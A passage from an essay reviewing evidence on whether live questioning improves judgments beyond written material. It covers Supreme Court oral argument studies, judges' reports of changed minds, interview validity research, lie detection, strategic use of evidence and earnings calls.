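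Phillips and Carter (2010), in *Source of Information or Dog and Pony Show*, compared hearings from 1963 to 1965 with hearings from 2004 to 2009 and concluded that their "information-seeking value" had declined. They studied only 35 cases, by Jacobi and Sag's count, and comparing two periods cannot show when the decline began. The justices may also be seeking as much information as before while adding a good deal of argument. They still ask about the same number of questions, even though hearings became shorter in 1970, but those questions make up a smaller share of what they say.

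### What the justices learn from each other

Persuasion can work only if the other justices are listening. In *Oral Arguments and Coalition Formation on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Black, Johnson and Wedeking studied the complete notes that Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun took during oral arguments. Both men tracked what their colleagues said and used it to write opinions those colleagues would be likely to support. Blackmun also wrote down predictions in some cases.

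Powell and Blackmun themselves hardly spoke at oral argument, according to Jacobi and Sag's figures. Both left the Court before the number of comments jumped in 1995, so justices were already using hearings to gauge their colleagues' views back when they argued with each other much less. Roberts has said that the hearing is "really the first time" the justices get clues about each other's views, and that they often use questions to bring out points for their colleagues.

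Such clues help a justice who needs four other votes, but they are not information about the case. A justice who notes that a colleague seems worried about a rule's effect on small businesses may find it easier to write an opinion the colleague will sign. The note does not show whether the rule would harm small businesses, unless the colleague's question also brought out a fact or argument the justice had missed.

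It is also hard to tell whether listeners change their minds. Epstein and colleagues looked more closely at Kennedy and Thomas, whose votes tended to follow the other justices' questions. Thomas was less likely to vote for a petitioner whom the conservative justices had questioned heavily. But when the liberal justices put more questions to the respondent, he was slightly more likely to vote for the respondent, though this result could be chance. A listener who learned from a lawyer's struggles would presumably turn against that lawyer whoever was asking. Thomas may instead have shared the conservatives' views from the start.

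Kennedy's votes look more like those of someone who was listening. He was significantly less likely to vote for a petitioner when the liberal justices had questioned that side heavily, although he usually voted with the conservatives. But he and the liberal justices might have reached the same doubts separately, from the same briefs.

### Points that first come up at the hearing

Lawyers sometimes tell the justices things that the briefs left out. Timothy Johnson traced points in majority opinions to issues raised only at the hearing, in a 2001 article that Jacobi and Sag cite on the information justices gather at oral argument. This is better evidence that hearings add information than any count of questions, because it compares the hearing with the documents. If a point that no brief made comes up at the hearing and then appears in the opinion, the justices must have found some use for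 it.

But the point may have come from a justice. In *Carpenter v. United States*, about whether police need a warrant for records of a cell phone's location, Justice Neil Gorsuch pressed the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, to assume that customers own those records. After almost three minutes, Alito stepped in and listed reasons they don't, such as that a customer can't make the company create the records or stop it from destroying them. Dreeben agreed that the reasons were good. Someone who traced that argument to the hearing would be right about where it came up, but Dreeben's answer added nothing to it.

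A new point in an opinion may also not have affected the vote. A justice who has already decided can pick up a good example at the hearing and use it to support the decision. The example improves the opinion and may make it easier for lower courts to apply, but it doesn't change which side wins.

### The telephone hearings of 2020

In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Court began hearing arguments by telephone. Any justice could interrupt at any time in the courtroom, but on the telephone Roberts called on the justices one at a time, in order of seniority, and each had a few minutes with each lawyer.

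Thomas had averaged three words per case in Jacobi and Sag's data and had once gone more than ten years without speaking at a hearing. But he asked questions at the first telephone hearing and at later ones, which suggests that his long silence in the courtroom was poor evidence that he had nothing to ask.

The new rules also limited when justices could speak. A justice could follow up on a vague answer only until the time ran out, and the next justice might not return to the subject. A justice who wanted to rescue a struggling lawyer, as Alito had rescued Dreeben, had to wait for a turn, and by then the lawyer might already have given a damaging answer.

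Equal turns also make question counts harder to interpret. If each justice has about the same time with both lawyers, the gap between the two sides' question counts should shrink, whatever the justices think of the case. A forecaster using an equation based on courtroom hearings could then mistake the effect of the timetable for a sign that the case was close. When the justices returned to the courtroom in October 2021, they resumed open questioning but added a round of individual turns at the end of each lawyer's time. Counts from before 2020 are therefore not directly comparable with later ones.

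### What a forecast from questions measures

A justice who decided against the petitioner months ago may still question its lawyer heavily to win over colleagues. This justice resembles the inspector who settled her verdicts before questioning any developer. Another justice may arrive undecided, ask just as many questions, and turn against the petitioner when its lawyer cannot explain a gap in the argument. A forecaster who counted the questions would predict both votes correctly, even though only the undecided justice learned anything from the lawyer.

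The forecast would also be more reliable for a justice who had already decided, because no answer would change the vote. If the questions in the first five minutes of every hearing predicted every vote perfectly, nothing the lawyers said afterward could have changed a vote. Very accurate early forecasts would therefore be a reason to doubt that the rest of the hearing affected the result.

A forecast based on a justice's questions measures the justice's state of mind. It cannot by itself show that the lawyer's answers were informative, because that state of mind may come from the answers, the briefs or long-held political views.

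## Does oral argument change votes beyond what the briefs would have done?

To find out whether the lawyers' answers affect the votes, researchers need a separate measure of how well each lawyer argued. Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers as he listened, and his grades became available when his private papers were made public in 2004.

Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, used his grades from 539 cases decided between 1970 and 1994 to test whether the side that argues better wins more votes. (Timothy Johnson later led the count of questions in 2,086 cases.)

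### Justice Blackmun's grades

Blackmun gave letter grades from A to F until 1974, marks out of 100 for the next three years, and marks from 1 to 8 after that. To put the three scales on a common footing, Johnson and colleagues turned each grade into a z-score:

z = (grade − average grade on that scale) / standard deviation of grades on that scale

Suppose the marks out of 100 averaged 75 with a standard deviation of 5, and the marks out of 8 averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An 80 in 1976 and a 6 in 1985 would both become a z-score of 1. The researchers subtracted the respondent's score from the petitioner's, so their measure compares two lawyers Blackmun heard in the same case.

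Blackmun might have given better grades to lawyers he agreed with, so Johnson and colleagues predicted only the other justices' votes. They also found that lawyers from the solicitor general's office, graduates of elite law schools and former Supreme Court clerks tended to get better grades, but that the grades did not simply reflect Blackmun's politics.

The other justices' politics also affect their votes, so Johnson and colleagues allowed for how close each justice was to the petitioner's position. They scored each justice from liberal to conservative and used the lower court's decision to work out whether the petitioner wanted a liberal or conservative result.

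On average, a justice had a 59.2 percent chance of voting for the petitioner, meaning to reverse the lower court. The chance rose to 77.9 percent when the petitioner's lawyer was clearly better and fell to 38.6 percent when that lawyer was clearly worse.

A justice ideologically far from the petitioner's position had a 39.6 percent chance of voting to reverse, and a justice close to it had a 76.3 percent chance. This range is about as wide as the one for argument grades, but the width of each depends on how large a difference in grades or ideology the researchers chose to compare. The similarity therefore doesn't show that argument matters as much as ideology.

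If lawyers help by clearing up confusion, a good argument should matter most in complex cases. Johnson and colleagues found no significant sign of this. But Chief Justice William Rehnquist, quoted in Venter's *The Case Against Oral Argument* (2017), said a hearing was most likely to change his view in areas of law he knew least. Both could be right, because an unfamiliar area is not always a complex one.

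The test for complex cases may also have been too weak to find a difference. The margin of error for the difference between two equal halves of a sample is twice as wide as the margin for the whole sample. If the margin was about the size that Corley and Feldman found in their later study of mostly the same cases, the grades could have mattered three times as much in the complex half as in the other half without the difference being significant. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that lawyers' answers inform the justices.

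### A strong case can earn both the grade and the vote

*Does Oral Argument in the U.S. Supreme Court Really Matter?* (2011) said that Blackmun's papers had let scholars establish a "causal link" between oral argument and votes. The political scientist Jeffrey Lax explained in 2012 on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, why he was not convinced.

Suppose the law strongly favors the petitioner, whose lawyer answers every question well. Blackmun gives the lawyer a high grade, and seven of the other justices vote to reverse. They might have voted the same way after reading only the briefs. If so, "arguments affect nothing," in Lax's words, because the strength of the case produced both the grade and the votes.

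A strong case could also lead to a high grade by attracting a better lawyer. The best lawyers can choose their clients, and Lax suggests that they probably prefer cases that are easier to win. Controlling for lawyers' credentials removes part of this problem, but two lawyers with the same credentials can still have very different cases to argue.

Johnson and colleagues had anticipated the objection in a footnote. They argued that the Court mostly takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position, so the grades more plausibly reflect the lawyers' arguments than the facts. They also said they left case facts out of their equation so that their findings would apply across all areas of law. Lax accepted the second point but thought it meant they could not claim to have found a cause.

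Lax's argument is stronger. A case can be difficult without being evenly balanced. In the larger sample that Epstein and colleagues studied, petitioners won 62 percent of the time, sometimes by 9–0. Even a modest advantage on the law could both help a lawyer answer questions and attract votes.

He also worried that Blackmun's politics might have affected the grades. The check on the grades used Blackmun's ideology score, which changed over the years, and reversed its sign for lawyers on the liberal side, so it treated all the liberal-side lawyers Blackmun heard in a given year as equally far from him. If Blackmun disliked the more radical ones and marked them down, and his colleagues disliked them too, the grades would predict votes for a reason that had little to do with skill.

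Hostile questioning could produce the same pattern. If five justices have already decided against a lawyer, they may interrupt so often that the lawyer never finishes an answer. Blackmun would then have heard a poor performance from a lawyer whose case was already lost.

Lax also asked what the justices could be learning. If information helps a liberal justice move the law to the left, it is hard to see why the same information would win over a conservative. He suggested that a good lawyer may attract both by making a position clearer. In a common model of political choice, a justice's expected dissatisfaction with a legal rule is:

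distance² + variance

Distance is how far the rule is, on average, from what the justice wants, and variance measures uncertainty about how the rule will work in practice. A clear rule at distance 3 with a variance of 1 scores 10 (3² + 1). A vague rule at distance 2 with a variance of 8 scores 12 (2² + 8). The justice prefers the clear rule because its score is lower, even though it is further from what the justice wants.

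A hearing that worked like this would change votes, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. The position with weaker legal support could be the clearer one just because its lawyer explained it better.

### Adding the briefs

Johnson and colleagues had no measure of the briefs, so they couldn't separate the effect of a good oral argument from that of a good brief. Corley and Feldman tried to fill this gap by finding the briefs for 489 of the 539 cases and measuring how well each brief was written and how many Supreme Court precedents it cited.

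Corley and Feldman scored the writing in the briefs with BriefCatch, a program that checks legal prose for things like long sentences, weak transitions and jargon, and combines the results into a score out of 100. Briefs on each side averaged about 74. Lawyers with elite credentials tended to score higher, which they took as a sign that the program measures something real.

They then estimated how the two measures, along with the oral argument grades, the lawyers' credentials and the justices' ideology, each related to 3,315 individual votes. The table converts their results into odds. Most rows show how the odds change when the petitioner's advantage grows by one standard deviation. Credentials are either elite or not, so that row compares a case in which only the petitioner has an elite lawyer with one in which the sides are equal.

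| Petitioner's advantage | Odds of a vote for the petitioner multiplied by | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Better-written brief | 0.8 | No |
| More precedents cited (about 20) | 1.35 | Yes, narrowly |
| Better oral argument grade | 1.7 | Yes |
| Elite lawyer on one side only | 1.8 | Yes |
| Justice closer in ideology | 4.0 | Yes |

The oral argument grades still predicted votes. A justice had a 48 percent chance of voting for the petitioner when the grades favored the respondent by one standard deviation more than average, and a 74 percent chance when they favored the petitioner by the same amount. The table also compares the grades with ideology more fairly, by changing each by one standard deviation, and ideology matters a good deal more.

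Better writing didn't help. The side with the better-written brief did slightly worse, though that could be chance, and the margin of error allows for a benefit of at most about 10 percent in the odds. This seems to conflict with what the justices say. Chief Justice Roberts compared reading a bad brief to "hacking through a jungle with a machete", and Justices Scalia and Alito also told an interviewer that poor writing hurts a case. They may well dislike such briefs and still vote for the side that filed them.

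The result for precedents is less secure than the one for oral argument. It is statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a benefit from citing more cases. Based on the rounded figures, it narrowly misses significance on the stricter and more common two-tailed test. Lax's objection also applies, since a side with the law in its favor has more cases to cite.

Neither measure of the briefs resolves Lax's objection, because neither measures how strong the case is. A skilled lawyer can write a clear, lively brief for a hopeless appeal. A count of precedents comes closer, but it gives the same weight to a decision that settles the question and one that the lawyer mentions in passing. Two petitioners might each cite 30 cases in equally good prose, though only one has a precedent that settles the question. That petitioner's lawyer will probably find the questions at oral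 argument easier to answer and win more votes, and the extra votes will show up in the equation as an effect of oral argument.

The comparison between briefs and oral argument is also uneven. Blackmun, an experienced justice, graded the oral arguments, while a computer program scored the briefs. As Corley and Feldman acknowledge, his grades combined substance and style, but their measures of the briefs cover only prose and one part of the legal argument. If Blackmun had graded the briefs as well, the effect of oral argument might have looked much smaller.

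Corley and Feldman's results also suggest that there is a lot of room for Lax's explanation. Their equation allows for something about a case, beyond the factors in the table, to push all the justices toward one side. These pushes are large, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.55 for the effect of the grades. They could come from the facts, the law, the justices' private discussion, or parts of the hearing that the grades missed.

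The equation assumes that these pushes are unrelated to the grades, which Lax doubts. If the two had a fairly weak correlation of about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the grades would predict votes as well as they do even if no lawyer had ever changed a justice's mind.

A researcher would learn more by rerunning the same case with a different lawyer or no hearing. The Court has never run that experiment, but something close to it happened when Chief Justice Rehnquist missed 44 oral arguments in 2004 while being treated for thyroid cancer. According to Venter, he also missed the private conferences, yet wrote the Court's opinion in four of the cases.

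Rehnquist's absence shows that a justice can decide a case without attending the hearing, as many judges on other courts do. The Oklahoma Supreme Court decided more than a thousand cases over ten years and heard oral argument in only twelve. But nobody knows how Rehnquist would have voted if he had been in the courtroom. If attending hearings changed his vote in one case in ten, his absence would have changed only four or five of his votes in the 44 cases, too few to detect by comparing his record with earlier years.

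### How often judges change their minds

A record of what a justice thought just before the hearing avoids much of Lax's objection. If one side's case is strong on paper, the justice should already favor that side after reading the briefs, so a later switch needs some other explanation.

Blackmun and Justice Lewis Powell left such records. *Voting Fluidity and Oral Argument on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Ringsmuth, Bryan and Johnson, 2013) compares the positions the two men took before oral argument with their later votes. It concludes that in "a significant minority of cases" the argument persuaded a justice to switch, and that high-quality lawyers played a central part.

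This is the best evidence that hearings change votes at the Supreme Court, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lawyers' answers. Both men followed their colleagues' remarks closely, so a colleague's question may have influenced them more than the reply. They may also have changed their minds after rereading the briefs, talking to their clerks or hearing something in the private conference.

Some early positions would probably have changed without oral argument, just because the justices had a few more days to think about the case. To measure the effect of argument, a researcher would need to know how often justices switch after spending the same extra time with only the briefs. Blackmun and Powell attended the arguments, so their records can't provide that comparison.

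Judges on lower courts have reported how often oral argument changes their minds. Richard Arnold of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept count for ten months and found that argument had changed his mind in 26 of 157 cases, or 16.6 percent. *Oral Argument* (Wolfson, 2002) repeats this count and adds a survey of Wolfson's colleagues on the Illinois Appellate Court. Venter collects figures from several other judges.

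| Who | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Arnold, Eighth Circuit | Cases in which argument changed his mind | 16.6% |
| Myron Bright, Eighth Circuit | Cases in which argument changed his mind | 31% |
| A third Eighth Circuit judge | Cases in which argument changed the judge's mind | 13% |
| Ilana Rovner, Seventh Circuit | Her estimate of how often argument changes her mind | 15–20% |
| Frank Easterbrook, Seventh Circuit | His estimate of how often argument can make a difference | 5–10% |
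| Warren Wolfson, Illinois | His estimate of how often argument "changes or makes up minds" | 5–10% |

(Venter reports 17 percent for another of Bright's colleagues, which is probably Arnold's count again.)

Arnold's figure is more useful than a general impression because it covers a definite set of cases. But it is one judge's count, and chance alone could have moved it anywhere between about 11 and 22 percent. The difference between Bright's 31 percent and his colleague's 13 percent may mean that Bright was easier to persuade, or that he arrived with less settled opinions, which are easier to change.

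The judges also don't all count the same thing. Wolfson's estimate includes cases where he was undecided and the argument helped him choose a side. Rehnquist said he left the bench "feeling differently" about a significant minority of cases, but that he seldom changed sides completely.

Wolfson first asked 16 of the 24 judges in his district how often oral argument affected their decisions in any way, including by confirming what they already thought. Their answers ranged from never to always. Six said at least half the time, four said between 20 and 40 percent, and six said 15 percent or less.

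The second question was how often, in those affected cases, argument changed the judges' minds about an issue. Ten judges said 5 percent or less, and the highest answer, from two judges, was 20 percent. These percentages cover only the affected cases, so if argument affects half of a judge's cases and changes the judge's mind in 5 percent of those, that is 2.5 percent of all the judge's cases. A judge can also change views on one issue and still favor the same side.

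So most of these judges rarely change their minds. Wolfson's court held oral argument in only about a quarter of its cases, and he explains that it looked for interesting or troublesome legal issues. Argument would presumably change minds there even less often if the court also heard it in the easy cases.

Venter tried to avoid relying on self-reports by studying 100 Seventh Circuit oral arguments heard by at least one of Judges Rovner, Easterbrook and Richard Posner. Several people listened to the questions and rated them as friendly, neutral or hostile. Venter inferred from the number and tone of the questions which side the judges favored, then compared that with the result. In about 10 percent of the cases, the side the judges seemed to favor lost.

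Venter suggests that argument may have changed the judges' minds in those cases. But their questions may have given a false impression of what they thought at the start. At the Supreme Court, the side with more questions wins about 41 percent of the time, and nobody would conclude that the justices changed their minds in all of those cases. The method can also miss real changes. A judge who changes sides after the first answer may spend the rest of the hearing questioning the other lawyer, so the result will match the questions.

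Venter argues more broadly that questioning can make judges less open to persuasion because of confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. A judge who doubts one side asks it hostile questions, hears its lawyer struggle, and becomes more certain. The 100 cases are compatible with this, but they would look much the same if the judges had been right about which side was weaker.

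The California Supreme Court could supply better evidence. Its justices discuss a case and draft an opinion from the briefs, then use oral argument to test the draft. Someone with access to those drafts could count how often the result changed after the hearing, without relying on memory or the tone of a question.

Even a reliable count of how often one judge switches would not show how often hearings change outcomes. Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three, so if all three judges initially agree, two must switch to reverse the result. If each switched in 16.6 percent of cases, the outcome would change in about 7 percent of cases if they switched independently and in the full 16.6 percent if they always switched together. The actual rate is probably in between, since the judges hear the same answers.

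### When a changed mind is an improvement

Suppose a judge must choose between two sides and one of them is right. Let f be the share of all decisions that the judge reverses after the hearing, and p the share of those reversals that are right. Each right reversal corrects a mistake, and each wrong one creates a mistake. Accuracy therefore rises by fp and falls by f(1 − p), which leaves:

change in accuracy = f(2p − 1)

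The inspector who reversed 20 of 100 verdicts, 14 of them correctly, has an f of 0.2 and a p of 0.7, and the formula gives her gain of 8 percentage points. With Arnold's rate of 16.6 percent, the value of the hearing depends heavily on p:

| Share of reversals that are right (p) | Change in accuracy | In Arnold's 157 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −3.3 points | About 5 more mistakes |
| 0.5 | 0 | No difference |
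| 0.6 | +3.3 points | About 5 fewer mistakes |
| 0.8 | +9.9 points | About 16 fewer mistakes |

No court study measures p, because many appeals have no agreed right answer. Arnold could count how often he changed his mind, but not how often the change was an improvement.

p may be below 0.5 even though judges presumably change their minds for a reason, because a judge who already gets most cases right from the briefs has more chances to undo a right decision than to fix a wrong one. If the judge starts at 70 percent accuracy and reverses decisions at random, only 30 percent of the reversals will be right. With Arnold's rate of reversals, accuracy would fall by 6.6 points. The answers have to be quite informative just to keep accuracy from falling.

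The judge's starting accuracy also limits how much oral argument can help. A judge who is right in 90 percent of cases after reading the briefs has only 10 percent left to correct. If that judge then changes 16.6 percent of votes after argument, at least 6.6 percent must be new mistakes, so accuracy can rise by no more than 3.4 points. A high rate of changed votes is therefore a good sign only when the judge's first judgments were often wrong.

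The formula compares the judge before and after the hearing, so the information it added is that difference minus what the judge would have gained by spending the same time on the briefs.

Judges' accounts of why they switch give some hints about p. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeals judge, said that when oral argument changed his mind, it was usually because the lawyer's performance fell short of the brief. Justice Ginsburg had seen few lawyers rescue a case that the judges expected them to lose, but she had seen several lose at least part of a case they might have won because of what came out under questioning.

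If the questions exposed a real weakness that the brief had hidden, those reversals were probably right. But a lawyer with a good case can also perform badly, and an unprepared lawyer can sound much like one with no case. Wolfson writes that when a lawyer avoids a question, the judges assume there is no good answer, and he admits that they sometimes overreact.

This makes it hard to defend oral argument with Blackmun's grades. To answer Lax, the grades must reflect the lawyers' skill and not just the strength of their cases. But if skilled lawyers are as likely to be on the wrong side as the right one, the votes they win through skill alone will often be mistakes, especially when the justices' first views were mostly correct. Skilled lawyers may also win votes by bringing out strengths that the brief had buried, in which case p could be high. The grades can't separate these two effects, because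 Blackmun gave a single mark for both style and substance.

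## Does questioning people live lead to better judgments where the outcome can be checked?

Unlike court votes, predictions of a student's grades or a company's profits can be checked against the actual results, and judgments about whether a volunteer in an experiment on lying told a true story can be checked against what the volunteer knows. Researchers have studied questioning in all three settings, and the results range from a large loss of accuracy to a large gain.

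### Predicting grades with and without an interview

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these students, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which each interviewer asks whatever seems useful. A year after medical school, they did not differ meaningfully from the students the school had picked first in dropout rates, grades, clinical work or honors.

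In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) begin with this case and then test whether an interview can make predictions worse. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, major and courses. Before predicting, they also learned the student's earlier GPA, which the researchers told them was the best predictor of grades. Most of them then predicted the GPA of a student they had not interviewed, using the same kind of records.

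The students' predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual grades when there was no interview, but only 0.31 when there was one. The interview lowered accuracy even though the students also had the records and spent 20 more minutes on the case. Predicting from the earlier GPA alone would have given a correlation of 0.65.

Some of the interviewees were secretly answering at random. They could answer only yes-or-no or either-or questions, and after a break halfway through, they chose each answer by looking at the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, they said yes, and otherwise they said no. They would answer yes to "Do you study on weekends?" and no to "Do you like your classes?"

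None of these interviews broke down. Interviewers who got random answers rated the information slightly more valuable than those who got truthful answers (3.31 against 3.00 on a four-point scale), and their predictions were no worse, though both differences could be due to chance. A third group, who could ask any question in any form, predicted about as badly.

Dana and colleagues offer two explanations. One is dilution, in which many weak clues lead people to rely less on a strong one, such as past grades. The other is sensemaking, people's ability to build a coherent story from almost any answers. They describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying calm after arriving 25 minutes late. She had the wrong start time and thought she was early, but nobody asked a question that would have revealed this.

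The loss of accuracy did not recur in a second study, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with the actual grades, compared with 0.26 for predictions made without an interview. The records were a poorer guide this time, so there was less good information for the interview to dilute. For example, two of the eight interviewees had the same earlier GPA, 3.29, but one went on to earn 4.00 and the other 2.83.

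The difference between the two results could be due to chance, and when Dana and colleagues pooled them, interviews still reduced accuracy overall. But the first study had only seven sets of grades to predict and the second had eight, so a few unusual students could have changed the result substantially. The evidence that interviews failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced accuracy.

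People nonetheless expect interviews to improve their predictions. In a third study, Dana and colleagues described the experiment to 169 students and asked which kind of interview they would want in order to predict accurately. More than half preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

An interview might still be worthwhile if it occasionally turned up a decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the movies will fail in the week he breaks his leg. Dana and colleagues concede that someone who mainly wants to avoid one kind of serious mistake could gain from interviews even if they lower accuracy on ordinary cases. They doubt that interviewers can tell real broken legs from false alarms, but their study, which used seven ordinary sets of grades, could hardly test this.

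### Job interviews with fixed questions

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer usually scores the answers on a set scale. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed earlier research on how well different hiring methods predict job performance. The average correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones (Hough and Oswald, *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*). No other method in the review had a higher average correlation than structured interviews (Huffcutt and Murphy, *Structured interviews*).

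The table puts these figures beside those from the first grades experiment. Its last column shows how often someone using each method would pick the better of two people, where a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. It assumes that scores and outcomes both follow bell curves.

| Basis for the prediction | Outcome | Correlation | Better of two picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPA alone | Grades | 0.65 | 73% |
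| Student's judgment from records | Grades | 0.61 | 71% |
| Student's judgment from records and interview | Grades | 0.31 | 60% |
| Structured interview | Job performance | 0.42 | 64% |
| Unstructured interview | Job performance | 0.19 | 56% |

Earlier reviews had estimated the correlation between unstructured interviews and job performance at about 0.38, twice the new figure. Employers hire mostly people who interview well, so researchers never see how the rejected candidates would have performed, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The earlier reviews adjusted their figures upward to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argue that these adjustments were too large, because most of the studies tested people who already had the job and had not been selected by that interview. Critics dispute that this justifies removing most of the adjustments. The dispute affects estimates of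 how well interviews predict performance, but structured interviews predict it better than unstructured ones in the older reviews as well.

The advantage of structured interviews over unstructured ones is some evidence against the view that the value of questioning lies in following up. A fully structured interview is closer to a fixed questionnaire than to live questioning. But structured interviews also tend to stick to job-related questions and use consistent scoring, so their advantage may not come from fixing the questions in advance.

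These correlations also show only how well an interview predicts performance, not how much it improves on predictions from the candidate's application. The students who conducted interviews made more accurate predictions than the average unstructured job interview produces, but their predictions would have been even more accurate without the interviews.

### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50 percent. They recognized 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. These results bear on live questioning because interviewers often say they want to see how a person reacts.

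Seeing the speaker did not help. People who watched silent video did worse than people who heard the speaker or only read a transcript. Readers did about as well as people who could both see and hear the speaker, and any difference was small enough to be due to chance. A reader of the transcript has the same answers as someone in the room, so the useful information seems to be in the words.

Taking part in the conversation did not clearly help either. In experiments that directly compared people who talked with the speaker and people who only watched, the two groups did about equally well. Across all the studies, onlookers were slightly more accurate, at 54 percent compared with 52 percent for those in the conversation. Those in the conversation also judged more statements true, about 65 percent compared with 56 percent for onlookers. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to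 treat someone they are talking to as a liar.

Police officers, judges, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies were no better than other people at detecting lies when both groups judged the same statements.

One result does favor live questions. Lies were easier to spot when the speaker had no time to prepare, as with an unexpected question. But the difference was only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

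Hartwig and Bond concluded in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) that people are bad at spotting lies mainly because liars give few signs of any kind, and less because people look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes. If so, an interviewer can't do much better by watching more closely, and has to get the liar to say something that a truthful person would not.

Bond and DePaulo note that in daily life people usually discover a lie days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. But in most experiments, the person judging the statement has nothing to check it against.

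### Why it can help to hold back evidence

The strategic use of evidence is an interviewing method for someone who has a relevant fact and can keep it from the suspect for a while. Suppose a laptop disappears from a storeroom, and the door log shows that an employee's card opened the room that evening. The log doesn't prove theft, because employees also go there for stationery. Suppose that, given the log, there is a 50% chance that the employee is guilty.

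1. The interviewer says nothing about the log and asks the employee to describe the evening.
2. The interviewer then asks narrower questions, such as which rooms the employee entered and whether anyone else had the card. These rule out innocent explanations that a guilty employee might otherwise invent later.
3. An innocent employee has little reason to hide the visit and will probably mention it. A guilty one wants to seem far from the storeroom and, not knowing about the log, may deny going there.
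4. The interviewer compares the account with the log, and only then reveals the log and asks about any contradiction.

Suppose that 60 percent of guilty employees deny the visit, and that 10 percent of innocent employees also deny it because they forgot or panicked. A guilty employee is then six times as likely as an innocent one to deny the visit, so a denial raises the chance of guilt from 50 to 86 percent. An interviewer who judges everyone who denies the visit to be guilty and everyone else to be innocent will be right 75 percent of the time.

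The log is useful for testing an employee's account only while the employee doesn't know about it. If the interviewer mentions it at the start, a guilty employee can say, "Yes, I went in for some envelopes." Innocent employees say much the same, so the interviewer can no longer use the answer to tell the two groups apart and is back to even odds.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the method with 82 police trainees in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). Each trainee questioned a volunteer who played a suspect and either lied or told the truth. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85 percent of the suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when their questioner had learned the method.

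Both groups of trainees had evidence, so the gain came from how they used it in the interview. The gain is unusually large. Among the 292 groups for which Bond and DePaulo had percentages, none of them specially trained, the highest average accuracy was 73 percent.

The result is also uncertain. With about 41 trainees in each group, the trained interviewers' advantage over untrained ones could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11 to 48 percentage points. Bond and DePaulo warn that researchers in this field have repeatedly announced high detection rates that were probably luck in small samples. But this result has a clear explanation, and even an 11-point advantage would be larger than the untrained interviewers' advantage over guessing.

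The method depends on the suspect not guessing what the interviewer knows. A cautious liar may admit to anything a camera or a log could have recorded. The method also fails if innocent people have their own reasons to hide the same fact, such as a secret meeting in the storeroom.

### What analysts learn on earnings calls

Most large American companies hold a conference call with financial analysts a few hours after publishing their quarterly results. Managers read prepared remarks and then take questions. The analysts already have the press release, so the documents come before the questions, as in a Supreme Court case.

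Pronk, Matsumoto and Roelofsen (2011), in *What Makes Conference Calls Useful?*, studied more than 10,000 transcripts. They found that the managers' prepared remarks and the questions and answers both added information to the press release, but the questions and answers added relatively more. This advantage was greater for companies that more analysts followed. When a company had done badly, its managers disclosed more in their prepared remarks, yet the questions and answers became relatively more important.

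Share prices can be used to measure how much traders learn from each part of an earnings call held while the market is open. If traders learn something that changes their view of a company, they buy or sell and the price moves. Suppose a share stands at $50.00 when the call begins, $50.40 when the prepared remarks end and $49.60 when the questions end. It moved 0.8 percent during the remarks and 1.6 percent during the questions. The direction doesn't matter, because bad news is as informative as good news. If the share usually moves 0.3 and 0.4 percent at the same times on an ordinary day, the excess movement is 0.5 percentage points for the remarks and 1.2 for the questions.

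The comparison has to account for the question period being longer than the remarks. An earlier version of the study, in Roelofsen's *The Role of Analyst Conference Calls in Capital Markets*, estimates that the remarks last 18 minutes on average and the questions 28. A price that changed at random would move about a quarter further in 28 minutes than in 18. Roelofsen also points out that traders may need time to react to the remarks, so some of their reaction could fall in the question period and make the questions look more informative than they were.

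A price movement shows that traders changed their minds, and they can be wrong. Profit forecasts are a better test because they can be checked against the profits companies later report. Roelofsen compared analysts' forecasts of the next quarter's profits before and after more than 8,400 calls held between 2003 and 2005. After longer calls, analysts revised their forecasts more and the new forecasts were more accurate. An extra 1,840 words, roughly a quarter of an average call, improved accuracy modestly, by about 8 percent of the gap between the top and bottom quarters of all changes in accuracy.

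When Roelofsen separated the prepared remarks from the discussion, only the length of the discussion was significantly linked to better forecasts. This is weaker evidence for questioning than it sounds, because the estimate for the prepared remarks is so imprecise that the true effects could be equal. The two parts of the call also have almost identical estimates per thousand words for the size of the revisions.

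The transcripts also show that analysts respond when a presentation is shorter than expected. Roelofsen estimated the expected length of each presentation from the company's results and its habits. When a presentation was 745 words shorter than expected, the discussion was about 305 words longer. The discussion therefore made up at most about two fifths of the shortfall, and some of those words were the analysts' own questions. When presentations ran long, the discussion did not get shorter, so time limits probably don't explain the pattern.

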